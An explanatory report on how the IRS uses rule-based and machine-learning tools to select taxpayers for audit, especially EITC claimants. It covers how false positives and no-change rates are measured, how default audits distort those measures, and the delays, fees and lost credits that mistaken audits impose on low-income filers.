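# Fairness and harm when automated screening selects taxpayers for audit

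## How tax returns are selected for audit

In a tax audit, a tax authority checks a return after the taxpayer has filed it. Authorities can check only a small share of returns, and they now use software for much of the selection. These selection tools may be lists of rules, risk scores or machine-learning models. They make mistakes, and some of the people they pick have filed a correct return but must still answer the authority's letter, find the documents and wait. People now debate whether that burden falls fairly, above all in the United States, where the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes, and in the Netherlands, where the Dutch Tax Administration (the Belastingdienst) does so.

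Each year most US citizens work out what they owe in income tax and report it on a return, over 95% of them with a professional preparer or guided software. The IRS accepts most of what they report. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the audit rate for tax year 2014 at 0.54%. The rate had fallen to 0.3% for tax year 2021, the latest year for which the normal three-year limit on charging more tax has run out, according to the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026). For that year, the rate was 6.6% for people reporting income of $10 million or more and 0.2% for those reporting between $50,000 and $75,000.

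In fiscal year 2025, the IRS closed 441,578 audits of individuals, roughly one for every 370 individual returns it processed. The rate is low because audits take examiners' time, and the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026). The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (CFO Brew, *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*).

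### Types of audit

Most audits are conducted by mail. In a correspondence audit, the IRS writes to the taxpayer about one or a few items on the return and asks for documents that support them. If the taxpayer doesn't reply by the due date, the IRS generally disallows the item. An in-person audit can cover more issues and costs the agency far more. Correspondence audits made up 89% of the individual audits closed in fiscal year 2025. Across all kinds of taxpayer, in-person audits were only 19% of the total but accounted for $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion in extra tax that examiners recommended.

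The timing of an audit also matters, because it determines whether the taxpayer has the refund while the case is open. In a pre-refund audit the IRS holds the money until the case ends, while in a post-refund audit the taxpayer already has it and may have to give some back. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the IRS division that checks refundable credits works entirely by mail and mostly before the refund goes out, freezing the part of the refund that comes from the credit.

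The IRS selects a small number of returns for audit at random rather than on suspicion, through its National Research Program. It divides taxpayers into groups, draws returns at random within each, and has examiners check them almost line by line. These random audits made up about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014. The IRS uses them to measure how often returns are wrong. Ordinary audits cannot do this because they reveal errors only in returns that a person or system has singled out, not in the rest. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to test how other ways of selecting returns would have turned out.

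### The Earned Income Tax Credit

Most tax credits can only reduce a tax bill to zero, but if a refundable credit exceeds the tax owed, the government pays the taxpayer the difference. The largest refundable credit for low-income workers in the United States is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. As earnings rise, the credit increases, levels off, then falls to zero. For 2014 the maximum ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. Claims involving children therefore account for most of the money, and also for most of the difficulty in determining eligibility. A claimed child must be related to the taxpayer in one of several listed ways, live with the taxpayer for more than half the year, and generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. If two adults both qualify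 to claim the same child, tie-breaking rules decide which of them can.

Official estimates suggest that around 25% of EITC payments are improper, and many observers blame the complicated rules. Politics also contributed to the high audit rate for EITC returns, which Elzayn and colleagues trace to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement and House Republicans left the credit's funding alone. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.7% of EITC returns, more than twice the general rate, and these made up about 44% of all the individual returns it audited. That share may be falling. The IRS told GAO that it planned fewer audits of refundable credits by mail, and only 21% of the individual audits it closed in fiscal year 2025 arose from an EITC claim.

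### Selection tools, from simple to complex

The IRS's simplest tool is software that compares what taxpayers report with payment records from employers, banks and other payers. The IRS received 4.5 billion of these records in fiscal year 2025. When the figures disagree, it writes to the taxpayer. This matching programme closed 987,460 cases that year, about twice the number of audits, which the IRS counts separately. Matching costs little and works well for wages, but it fails for facts that no third party reports to the IRS, such as where a child lived for most of the year.

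Fixed rules catch some of those cases. Staff write each rule in advance to flag returns that meet a certain condition, such as another return using the same taxpayer number or a filing status that does not fit the rest of the claim. Anyone with access to the rules can see why one flagged a particular return. But a rule only separates returns into flagged and not flagged, so when the rules flag more returns than examiners can handle, the authority needs some way to rank them.

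Tax authorities use statistical scores to rank returns for audit. Analysts study past audits to find which features of a return tended to go with errors, then give each feature a weight so that every new return gets a score. Machine learning automates more of this work. An algorithm uses past audits with known outcomes to find which combinations of features predict an error, including combinations no analyst would have thought to try. IRS officials expect this to separate compliant from noncompliant taxpayers more accurately. The models also need a steady supply of audits, and officials warned that with fewer examiners they would have too few recent results to train new models, or to retrain old ones after a change in the tax law.

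Whether a screening tool uses scores or learning algorithms, someone must decide what it should look for. A return can be wrong because it claims too large a credit or because it leaves out income, and a model built to find wrongly claimed credits will rank returns differently from one built to find the most unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues therefore treat audit selection as partly prediction and partly a policy decision about which errors to pursue.

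These types are not clearly separated in practice. GAO classifies even a list of rules as "first-wave" artificial intelligence because it encodes expert knowledge in a computer system. IRS officials described a 2009 scoring model as machine learning, although it consisted of weighted rules. Older rule-based tools remain common. According to IRS officials, the eligibility rules that the agency uses to flag most of the EITC returns it audits have not changed since 2001.

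### One return through the Dependent Database

Those rules belong to the Dependent Database, an automated system that accounted for about three-quarters of audited EITC returns in 2014. Researchers have since linked it to unequal audit rates by race. In a hypothetical example of how it works, an unmarried father correctly claims the EITC for his daughter, who moved in with him in January and stayed all year.

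Before a taxpayer's return arrives, the IRS has already decided roughly how many audits it will do. A planning model uses the results of past audits, the available staff hours and the stock of suspicious returns to calculate a monthly number of audits for each type of case. Planners can adjust the model to favor more revenue, quicker audits, more replies from taxpayers or fewer audits that change nothing, and in recent years they have chosen revenue.

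The IRS's Dependent Database tests a return against its own rules and two outside sources. The Federal Case Registry holds child support orders and custody details, and Kidlink, a Social Security Administration file, links children's Social Security numbers to those of their parents. If either source contradicts the return, the system flags it automatically. The registry can be out of date because it relies on parents to report changes. If a girl moves in with her father and neither parent reports it, the registry still places her with her mother, even though Kidlink lists him as her parent. An IRS assessment in 2011 found the registry too unreliable to justify correcting returns without the usual audit procedure, but the agency went on using it as an indicator of risk. Kidlink records only parents and children, so it cannot directly confirm the claim of a grandmother or aunt who is raising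 a child and is entitled to a tax credit for the child.

Before the father's flagged return can be selected for audit, a second model scores it against all the other flagged returns. From 2009 until 2024 this was the Systems Research and Application model, which used 44 rules to predict whether an audit would change the return. Each rule had a confidence value, and a return's score depended on the total of those values and the number of rules it triggered. GAO found that a return could score lower than another even though it triggered all the same rules and more. Averaging can produce this result. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one return triggers a single rule with a confidence of 0.9, while another triggers that rule and a second one with a confidence of 0.5. The averages are 0.9 and 0.7, so the return that triggers more rules ranks lower.

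In 2024 the IRS replaced this model with a machine-learning model it had been developing since 2020. In trials, the new model selected largely different returns. The father's chance of an audit may therefore have changed a lot from one year to the next, even if his facts and the flag on his return stayed the same.

In the final step, software removes the returns that other programmes have already chosen, ranks the rest by score, and selects from the top until the planned workload is full. The cutoff score depends on how much time examiners have, so a return that would be audited in a well-staffed year might not be in a lean one. No examiner looks at a return before the system selects it, and no employee considers the taxpayer's circumstances until after the audit has begun. By then, if a father has claimed a credit for his daughter, the IRS will usually have frozen that part of his refund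 and sent him a letter asking for proof that she lived with him.

Other programmes rely more on human judgment. In some, examiners review the highest-ranked returns and decide which issues, if any, deserve an audit.

### The present scale

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI in the IRS's June 2025 inventory, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS listed 77 of the 126 as still in development. Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43, of which 18 were in operation. In most of these, the tool gives a risk score or a recommendation and an official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation, whereas the Dependent Database selects returns automatically.

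These figures are only a rough count of the tools that influence audits. The IRS listed four uses under operational efficiency instead of compliance, although they prioritize work, in some cases by identifying risky returns. GAO also found that the inventory omitted several tools for building criminal cases. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model it was developing to rank returns, because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

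Later reports point to continued growth in the IRS's use of AI. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a September report that found hundreds of uses, some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk. According to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), the Treasury's inspector general found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the agency's "high-impact" models. IRS policy applies that label to any AI that influences whether a taxpayer faces an audit. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency is also piloting AI agents for a later stage, giving them rote tasks once another system has flagged a possible fraud.

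The IRS's most ambitious plan is to bring some order to its selection tools as a group. Money reports that an IRS document that the trade publication Tax Notes obtained mentions more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for finding the most valuable cases. The IRS hired the data-analysis company Palantir to try to organize these and test three AI models for case selection. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an initial order in January 2025 of up to $1.8 million for six months, a second case-selection order in July 2025 of up to $2.39 million, and a further award in March 2026 of up to $2.25 million for a "selection and analytic platform". Money could not establish in May 2026 whether the partnership was going ahead, but these records suggest that it was. FindLaw describes the platform as a pilot that draws on the 100-odd systems and lets analysts see connections between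 taxpayers, companies, assets and transactions. The platform would compare a return with much of the data the IRS holds, whereas the Dependent Database uses only a few outside records about children.

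## What counts as a wrongly flagged taxpayer

A wrongly flagged taxpayer, or in statistical terms a false positive, is someone whom a tax authority picks for audit although the return was correct or the error was too small to matter. Suppose the IRS audits the father from the earlier example because the child support registry still places his daughter with her mother. His claim is correct, so he is a false positive. The definition depends only on the return, so it applies to him even if the registry entry made the flag reasonable, and whether he wins or loses the audit.

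### Hard cases

People often get their taxes wrong without meaning to. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, distinguish these errors from deliberate evasion but count both as misreports. That seems right for judging a selection tool, because a flag is a prediction about the return, not about the taxpayer's honesty. If a grandmother misreads the tie-breaking rules and claims a child whom the mother should have claimed, her return contains a real error, so the IRS did not flag her wrongly. She may have good grounds to object to a penalty, but that objection is about what happened after selection.

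Without a minimum error size, an audit that found a mistake of a few dollars would count as successful. Black and colleagues treat a return as wrong only if the taxpayer understated the tax by more than $200, and their findings were consistent at other thresholds. A flat threshold is convenient for research, but the same sum matters more to some taxpayers than to others. In 2014, $200 was 40% of the largest EITC that a worker without children could receive, but negligible for someone reporting $10 million.

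Black and colleagues record an overpayment as a negative misreport, which puts it below the $200 threshold, so an audited taxpayer who overpaid is a false positive. Authorities build selection tools to find underpaid tax, and this taxpayer had not underpaid, even though the return was wrong and the audit may lead to a refund. Official statistics are less clear about such cases. The IRS tracks mistaken audits mainly through its no-change rate. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) defines this as the percentage of audits that end with no change to the return. GAO also describes it as the percentage that yield no additional revenue. An audit that lowers someone's tax bill therefore counts as a no-change under GAO's wording but not under TIGTA's.

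The hardest case is a correct claim that the taxpayer cannot document. Suppose a boy lived with his grandmother all year, but the lease doesn't show this and his school letters went to his mother. The IRS asks for proof, the grandmother cannot supply enough, and it disallows the credit. She is a false positive under the definition used here, because the boy did live with her. Treating unproven claims as invalid would make a flag almost impossible to get wrong, since any failure to prove a claim would justify the audit. But the IRS cannot tell her file from that of someone who made up a grandson, so wrongly flagged taxpayers are much harder to count than to define.

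### Two error rates

Even if a tax authority knew which returns were wrong, it could state how often its tool wrongly flags people in two ways, and the two rates can differ greatly. In an invented example, an authority receives 100,000 returns, of which 10,000 are materially wrong. Its tool flags 2,000 returns, of which 1,400 are materially wrong and 600 are correct. The wrongly flagged returns make up 30% of all flagged returns, but only about 0.7% of the 90,000 correct returns.

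| | Wrong returns | Correct returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 8,600 | 89,400 | 98,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The tool flagged 2,000 people, of whom 600 had filed correctly, so 30% of the flags were mistaken. This share is called the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is the share of correct filers who were flagged, which is 0.67% (600 of 90,000). Both rates count the same 600 people, so an authority that wants to reassure the public can honestly quote 0.67%, and a critic can honestly quote 30%.

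For someone who has filed a correct return, the chance of being audited is 0.67%. An examiner opening a new file, or an official worried about wasted staff time, needs the 30% figure, which is the share of audits that fall on compliant people. Neither figure is enough to judge the tool. It does far better than picking 2,000 returns at random, which would have put about 90% of the audits on compliant people, but it misses 86% of the wrong returns.

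The false discovery rate depends heavily on the share of returns that are wrong. Suppose the same tool runs on another 100,000 returns, of which only 2,000 are wrong, and still catches 14% of wrong returns and flags 0.67% of correct ones. It flags 280 wrong returns and about 653 correct ones, so 70% of its flags are mistaken. The tool is no worse than before, but there are fewer errors to find. The same effect complicates comparisons between groups whose returns are wrong at different rates.

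The false positive rate depends on how many audits the authority does. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IRS division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 the next year, a fall of 53%. If the invented authority halved its audits to 1,000 and its tool stayed equally accurate, 30% of flags would still be mistaken, but the share of compliant filers flagged would halve to 0.33%.

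### The no-change rate and default audits

No authority has a complete table like the one above. The IRS's closest substitute for the false discovery rate is the no-change rate, which GAO found to be the IRS's main measure of how well the Dependent Database performs. Officials see a low rate as a sign of fairness as well as efficiency, because it suggests they are leaving compliant people alone.

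The published rate of audits that end without an adjustment tends to be too high for recent tax years. IRS managers told TIGTA that these audits usually close sooner than audits with an adjustment, so they are overrepresented in the early results. The rate may fall as the slower cases finish.

A more serious distortion makes the no-change rate too low. In April 2024 GAO reported that the IRS counts default audits as changes. In a default audit, the IRS closes the case against a taxpayer whose reply was missing or insufficient. The category also includes people who never signed the final report agreeing to the changes. When the IRS is holding the refund, a default automatically changes the return and the taxpayer doesn't get the money. The no-change calculation then treats that case the same as one in which the taxpayer replied and an examiner confirmed an error.

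In the invented example, suppose that 200 of the 600 compliant people never reply and lose by default. The authority then records no change in only 400 of its 2,000 audits, so the no-change rate is 20%, although 30% of the flags were mistaken.

IRS officials told GAO that between 25% and 36% of audits selected through the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer didn't respond, depending on the fiscal year between 2017 and 2022. In fiscal year 2023, nonresponse accounted for about 60% of default audits. People fail to reply for many reasons, including moving house and difficulty reading English, and nobody knows how many of them had correct returns. Officials accept that some did, but said past research had not pointed to a large number of eligible people among those who didn't reply. Even if only a minority were compliant, the recorded no-change rate could be noticeably too low. If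 30% of audits end without a reply and one in five of those taxpayers was compliant, the rate is 6 percentage points too low.

GAO recommended that the IRS calculate three no-change rates: one for all audits, one that excludes every default audit, and one that excludes only defaults in which the taxpayer never replied. The invented tool's audits can illustrate these rates, in proportions similar to those GAO reported. Of the 2,000 people audited, 600 never reply, including the 200 with correct returns. Another 400, all with wrong returns, send insufficient documents. The remaining 1,000 audits end in a proper finding, which is no change in 400 cases and a change in 600.

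| Audits included | No-change audits | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| All audits | 400 of 2,000 | 20% |
| All except default audits | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| All except those with no reply | 400 of 1,400 | 29% |

The true share of mistaken flags in this example is 30%. The 29% rate comes close only because the example assumes that taxpayers who didn't respond were compliant about as often as everyone else. If nearly all of them had known their claims were wrong and given up, the true share would be nearer 20%. The rate that excludes all defaults is too high because everyone in the example whose documents were inadequate had a wrong return. None of the three rates can establish the true share, but they show officials roughly how much the headline figure depends on cases in which no examiner saw adequate evidence.

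The IRS agreed to the recommendation and said in January 2025 that it planned to include the three rates in its annual review of the Dependent Database that June. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July 2026, with no later update.

### How past audits shape later ones

The IRS uses the results of past audits to plan new ones, so a misleading statistic about past audits can also distort future ones. GAO found that the IRS's planning model uses historical no-change, default and response rates, and that planners assume future audits will turn out much like past ones. The scoring model in use until 2024 was also trained on past audits to predict which returns would end in a "change". If a system like this treats an unanswered letter as a confirmed error, it can come to select people because they are unlikely to answer.

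In a second invented example, an authority audits 1,000 people who have lived at one address for years and 1,000 who move often. Among the settled group 70% of returns are wrong, compared with 62% among the movers, so the movers are more compliant. Of the 300 settled people with correct returns, 30 don't answer the audit letter and lose by default. Many movers never see the letter, and 190 of the 380 with correct returns lose by default. The authority therefore records changes in 730 audits of settled people and 810 audits of movers.

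Planners see in these records an 81% success rate for movers and 73% for settled taxpayers, so they shift resources toward movers. An algorithm trained on the records also learns to associate features common among movers, such as a recent change of address, with "change", and it raises the scores of returns that have them. If the authority now audits 500 settled people and 1,500 movers, and everything else stays the same, the number of wrongly flagged people rises from 680 to 720. Yet the authority's main measure, the recorded no-change rate, improves from 23% to 21%, because more of the compliant people audited are now movers, who tend not to reply.

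The next round of data will again show an 81% success rate for movers. The error can do damage without growing every year, because only better information about the taxpayers who don't respond could contradict it.

GAO's concern was partly about race. IRS officials told GAO that their research had found Black taxpayers less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters, so a system that favors likely defaults could select more Black taxpayers even without data on race. But the officials also estimated that the records overstate noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and everyone else. If so, defaults would not make Black taxpayers look less compliant by comparison. This objection is relevant, but it rests on an estimate about people whom the same officials called difficult to study. It also leaves open whether the system favors people of any race who tend not to respond.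 GAO described a possible problem and did not measure how often it occurs.

The most suggestive evidence comes from the pilot of the machine-learning model that the IRS adopted in 2024. The model had a lower no-change rate than its predecessor, but a high share of the audits it selected ended in default. This could happen if the model had picked up signs of nonresponse, or if it was better at finding false claims and people who make false claims tend not to defend them. The IRS told GAO that it planned to examine its pilot models with and without the nonresponse cases, which would help separate the two explanations.

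Dollar figures have the same flaw as the no-change rate if the IRS counts refunds withheld from taxpayers who didn't respond as revenue protected. GAO recommended that the IRS also consider the revenue an audit protects, which would at least distinguish a large error from a trivial one. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS was judging its new EITC scoring model by dollars assessed, revenue protected and the no-change rate.

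Some IRS models avoid this loop because they don't learn from audit results. The divisions that deal with small businesses and large companies have developed models that look for unusual patterns in current returns. Defaults can't mislead these models during training, but an unusual return is not necessarily wrong. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for showing whether the models did better than the methods they replaced, and recommended using audit results to monitor and refine them. That is sensible as long as the IRS keeps unanswered audits separate from confirmed errors. Otherwise, it would introduce the same problem into these models.

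The opposite danger is too little feedback, as the IRS loses examiners and completes fewer audits. According to IRS officials cited in Government Executive (2026), weaker models could make it harder for the agency to reduce the number of audits that end without a change.

### Selective labels and random audits

Defaults distort an authority's audit results, and the authority has no results for the returns it didn't audit. Researchers call this second gap the selective labels problem. In the first invented example, the authority could estimate how many of its 2,000 flags were mistaken. It could not calculate the share of compliant filers it had flagged, because it wouldn't know that there were 90,000 of them. It also wouldn't know that it had missed 8,600 wrong returns.

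This also makes it hard to compare one tool with another. If a new tool picks returns that the old one passed over, nobody knows how those audits would have ended. This problem arose with the IRS's 2024 scoring model, which chose largely different returns from its predecessor. Analysts can't simply extrapolate from the returns that the IRS did audit, because it chose them on suspicion. For example, a rule might flag a claim for a nephew only if another taxpayer has claimed the same boy. Audits of those returns will turn up many errors, and a model trained on them may give a high score to every claim for a nephew, including the great majority that no one else disputes.

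One remedy is to audit some returns that a new tool selects. TIGTA describes two such pilots that the IRS developed in 2024. One was for a machine-learning model that would replace the existing eligibility rules, and the other was for a model designed to detect doubtful business expenses on returns claiming refundable credits. Both use post-refund audits. Such a pilot can show how many of the new tool's flags are mistaken but not what the tool misses.

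Analysts can use the random audits of the National Research Program to estimate how common errors are among all filers. The IRS did between about 13,500 and 15,500 of these audits a year from 2010 to 2014. To make the estimate, analysts weight each result by the number of taxpayers that the return represents.

Researchers can also use these audits to test a tool that no authority has ever run. They score the randomly chosen returns without using the audit results, flag those with the highest scores, and then check the results to see which flags were right. Black and colleagues flagged 0.644% of returns, the average share that the IRS audited in those years. Because every return in the sample has a known outcome, researchers can also count the compliant people the tool would leave alone and the errors it would miss, and so calculate both error rates. Black and colleagues also found in the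 same data that errors above $200 become more common as income rises.

Random audits also have limits, because a return counts as "correct" in these data when an examiner finds nothing wrong, and examiners miss errors. Black and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. The IRS adjusts for undetected errors when it estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO reported in 2024 that this adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion, and that the IRS had not analyzed what causes the undetected errors.

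An adjustment of this kind can correct a national total, but it can't identify the returns that examiners got wrong. A wealthy evader whose audit found nothing stays in the data as a compliant taxpayer. If a tool flags that person, researchers testing it will wrongly count a false positive. A model trained on the same data will also tend to score similar returns too low. The measured error rates are therefore least reliable for people who hide income in the most complicated ways.

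The sample of about 72,000 audits over five years is also small. It is enough for national averages but includes few cases of any rare kind, such as aunts raising nephews in one particular state. People selected at random may still not answer letters, which can make these results less clear too. Random audits also put some people with correct returns through an almost line-by-line check, which limits how many audits an authority can reasonably do.

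The IRS is changing how it selects returns for its research audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap* describes AI models that help choose a representative sample. According to GAO's 2024 review, the new process is also meant to help identify noncompliance. These aims conflict because a sample that favors suspicious returns no longer resembles the population. Analysts can correct for this if they know each return's chance of selection. At the time of that review, the IRS had not finished documenting the models' key components and technical specifications.

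## What a mistaken audit costs the taxpayer

When the IRS audits a father whose daughter did live with him all year, he first notices that his refund hasn't arrived. He has to find out why, gather proof, send it in and wait. He gets the money months late if he manages all this, and otherwise loses a credit he was entitled to and might not claim it again.

### The frozen refund

For many low-income workers, the tax refund is a large part of the money they receive in a year. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) studied about 510,000 people whose EITC claims the IRS had audited by mail while holding their refunds. Those with no self-employment income reported an average of about $17,100 for the year and expected a refund of about $5,700, equal to a third of that income. The self-employed reported about $14,500 and expected $4,500.

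The IRS usually sends its first letter four to eight weeks after the taxpayer files, and allows 30 days for a reply. If it gets no reply, it writes again. The case lasts about six months, but can end sooner if the taxpayer and the examiner agree, or run longer if the taxpayer keeps sending documents. Someone who defends a correct claim may therefore wait longer than someone who gives up.

The National Taxpayer Advocate heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organization inside the IRS that helps people in disputes with the agency. According to the Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), audits of people with incomes under $50,000 took an average of 228 days in fiscal year 2025. Not all of those audits froze a refund, but the IRS does most of its refundable credit checks before it pays.

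The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes taxpayers who waited weeks or months for refunds they needed for rent, groceries or medical bills. Processing filters, not audits, had stopped those returns. The 1.1 million people with late refunds waited about five and a half weeks on average, and an audit usually takes several times as long.

The IRS pays interest on delayed refunds, but the interest covers little of the damage. At an illustrative rate of 7% a year, a $5,700 refund delayed by seven and a half months earns about $250. A tenant who has fallen behind on rent may already have paid more than that in late fees or borrowed at a much higher rate.

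### Time, documents and fees

To keep the credit, a parent typically has to prove how they are related to the child and where the child lived, using documents such as a birth certificate and school records. Self-employed people may also need records of their income and expenses. In fiscal year 2025, examiners spent an average of only 1.2 hours on a mail audit of someone with an income under $50,000, but that figure excludes the taxpayer's time. A parent may have to ask a school, a landlord and a clinic for letters covering more than half the year, and may need to take unpaid time off work to collect them.

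A taxpayer who doesn't understand what the IRS wants will probably call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution* explains that the audit letter gives a general phone number and doesn't name an examiner. In fiscal year 2019, the main line for these audits received about 1.1 million calls, and staff answered 392,000 of them. The answer rate was no better in the 2026 filing season, when employees answered 34% of calls to the IRS's compliance and other lines outside its main account service, after an average wait of 27 minutes. The 2026 figures cover a wider group of lines, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

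A taxpayer audited by mistake could pay an adviser to reply for them. The fee is a loss even if they win, because winning only gives them what they were already owed. A $700 fee to defend a $3,500 credit would take a fifth of it. Free legal clinics help some people with low incomes, but only 3% of the low-income taxpayers audited in fiscal year 2019 had a professional during the audit, although 55% had used one to prepare the return.

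The stress of a mistaken audit is harder to measure. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded* examined cases in which taxpayers went to court over a denied claim and the IRS conceded. Taxpayers often recover some or all of the credit when the IRS reviews their case again, but until then they live with uncertainty, delay and the cost of the dispute. People who go to court are unusually persistent, so the study provides little evidence about those who were overwhelmed by the first letter.

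### A valid credit lost through silence

Taxpayers most often lose an EITC audit because they don't reply. In the audits that Guyton and colleagues studied, about 11% of the notices never reached the taxpayer, and about another 42% got no reply. The IRS refused the whole credit in more than 90% of the audits. It allowed the full claim for only 7.5% of self-employed taxpayers and 8.9% of the others.

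Many of the people who lost the credit were probably not eligible for it, but only about 15% of audited taxpayers signed a form agreeing that the IRS was right to refuse it. Guyton and colleagues presume that some of the others who lost the credit were eligible, but do not estimate how many.

Among audited people with incomes under $50,000, the share who failed to respond rose from 47.2% in fiscal year 2023 to 64.3% in 2025, while the no-change rate fell from 11.6% to 2.9%. The National Taxpayer Advocate, like GAO, raised the concern that the no-change rate may be falling because the IRS picks people who are unlikely to respond.

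The figures support part of that concern. If every audit without a response ended in a change, the no-change rate among people who did respond fell from about 22% to 8%. Nonresponse therefore cannot explain the whole decline. The IRS may have become better at finding wrong claims, or stricter about the documents it accepts.

Losing one audit can also make the next claim harder. A taxpayer whose credit the IRS has refused must attach an extra form to claim it again, and some tax software can't file that form electronically. If the IRS decides the taxpayer recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules, it can ban them from the credit for two years. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Taxpayers Can Lose Thousands When the IRS Doesn't Follow Its Own Procedures* reports that the IRS often failed to follow its own rules when imposing these bans, and that taxpayers in the study lost an average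 of about $4,100 for each year they were banned. For someone who was eligible all along, a two-year ban would add about $8,200 to the original loss.

### Giving up later claims

An audit can change what people claim long after it ends. This effect is hard to measure because the IRS picks suspicious returns, and people who file them might have behaved differently anyway. Guyton and colleagues addressed this problem by using flagged returns near the cutoff score, where selection depends partly on chance factors such as how many returns arrive at that point in the season. As a result, the IRS audited some people and passed over others with similar scores and flags.

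The researchers compared the 510,000 audited taxpayers with about 981,000 who had been flagged but not audited. All had filed as single people or heads of household for tax years 2008 to 2015. The researchers weighted the groups to make them alike in income, age, number of children, filing history and why they were flagged. They then measured how much the gap between the groups changed after the audit.

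One year later, about 65% of the unaudited group claimed the EITC. The rate was about 30 percentage points lower among those audited, so the audit had cut claims roughly in half. The share filing any return fell by 22 points among the self-employed and 15 points among the others. Average refunds dropped by $1,700 to $1,800 in the first year. Over seven years, the loss came to about $5,200 for the self-employed and $7,000 for the rest.

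These effects are large, but not all of them are harmful. Everyone in the sample was among the riskiest 6% of EITC claimants by score, and an ineligible person who stops claiming is doing what the IRS wants. In the year after an audit, a child from the audited return was also 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to be claimed by a different taxpayer, who may have been the one entitled to claim the child. When the researchers counted credits on those other returns too, the fall in claims shrank from about 30 points to between 19 and 20.

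People whose audit letter never reached them cut their later claims about as much as people who replied and lost, though they may have known only that the money never came. The taxpayers most likely to be picked for audit were also the most likely to keep claiming afterwards. If the IRS's scores are any guide to who is ineligible, the audits did more to discourage the claimants who were more likely to be eligible.

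The best test of whether audits deter eligible people from claiming would be to follow those who proved their claims. In the main sample, their later claiming fell by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with unaudited people. Guyton and colleagues call this comparison "naive" because people who prove their claims differ from those who don't. Among people who proved their claims in the wider sample of EITC mail audits, the fall was only 2 points for the self-employed, and wage earners later claimed slightly more often than unaudited people. It is well established that these audits reduce later claims, but much less certain that they deter taxpayers who successfully defend a claim from claiming again.

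### Why the same letter costs some people more

Income affects both how the IRS audits people and how they respond. The National Taxpayer Advocate's figures for fiscal year 2025 show the differences:

| Taxpayer's income | Taxpayer failed to respond | No change | Audited by mail | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 64.3% | 2.9% | 94.3% | 228 days |
| $50,000 to under $10 million | 23.5% | 17.7% | 80.8% | 271 days |
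| $10 million or more | 0.4% | 38.3% | 9.4% | 544 days |

Almost two-thirds of the lowest-income taxpayers don't reply to the audit letter, while almost all of the highest-income taxpayers do. Some of the difference must come from people who know their claims are wrong. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service also points to practical obstacles that are more common among people with low incomes. Limited English or weak reading skills make the letter harder to understand, and earlier studies by the Advocate found that many people audited by mail may not realize it. Frequent moves make the letter less likely to arrive. In fiscal year 2019, about 14% of the low-income taxpayers who didn't respond may never have known of the audit, because the post office returned the first notice to the IRS.

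True claims can also be harder for some taxpayers to prove. A married couple who have lived in one house for ten years can document a child's address with almost any letter from the school. A father who shares custody may need to show which nights his daughter spent with him, even though her school and doctor send their letters to her mother. A worker who is paid in cash and has no bank account lacks the statements that would confirm his earnings.

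Suppose a cleaner earns $17,000 and is counting on a $5,700 refund to pay two months of overdue rent. The IRS freezes the refund and asks for proof that her son lives with her. A business owner with an income of $12 million also gets an audit notice and forwards it to her accountant, who may charge her $30,000. Her audit will probably last more than twice as long as the cleaner's, and in-person audits at her income level take examiners about 117 hours on average.

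The business owner pays far more in dollars, and an audit can intrude on her affairs in ways that a request for school records does not. The $30,000 is also a real cost if her return was correct, which it may well have been, since 38% of audits at her level end without a change. But it is a quarter of one percent of her income, and she can still pay her bills. The cleaner has temporarily lost a third of her income, and if she loses the apartment because of the delay, she may also miss the next letter.

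### When a check becomes a serious harm

A tax authority could not operate if every request for a receipt counted as serious harm. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tried to distinguish minor burdens from significant effects in guidance attached to a letter to the Dutch Tax Administration. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) concludes that some extra time and effort, a light, routine check that people can expect, and a higher chance that the tax authority will find a real mistake do not normally have a significant effect on someone.

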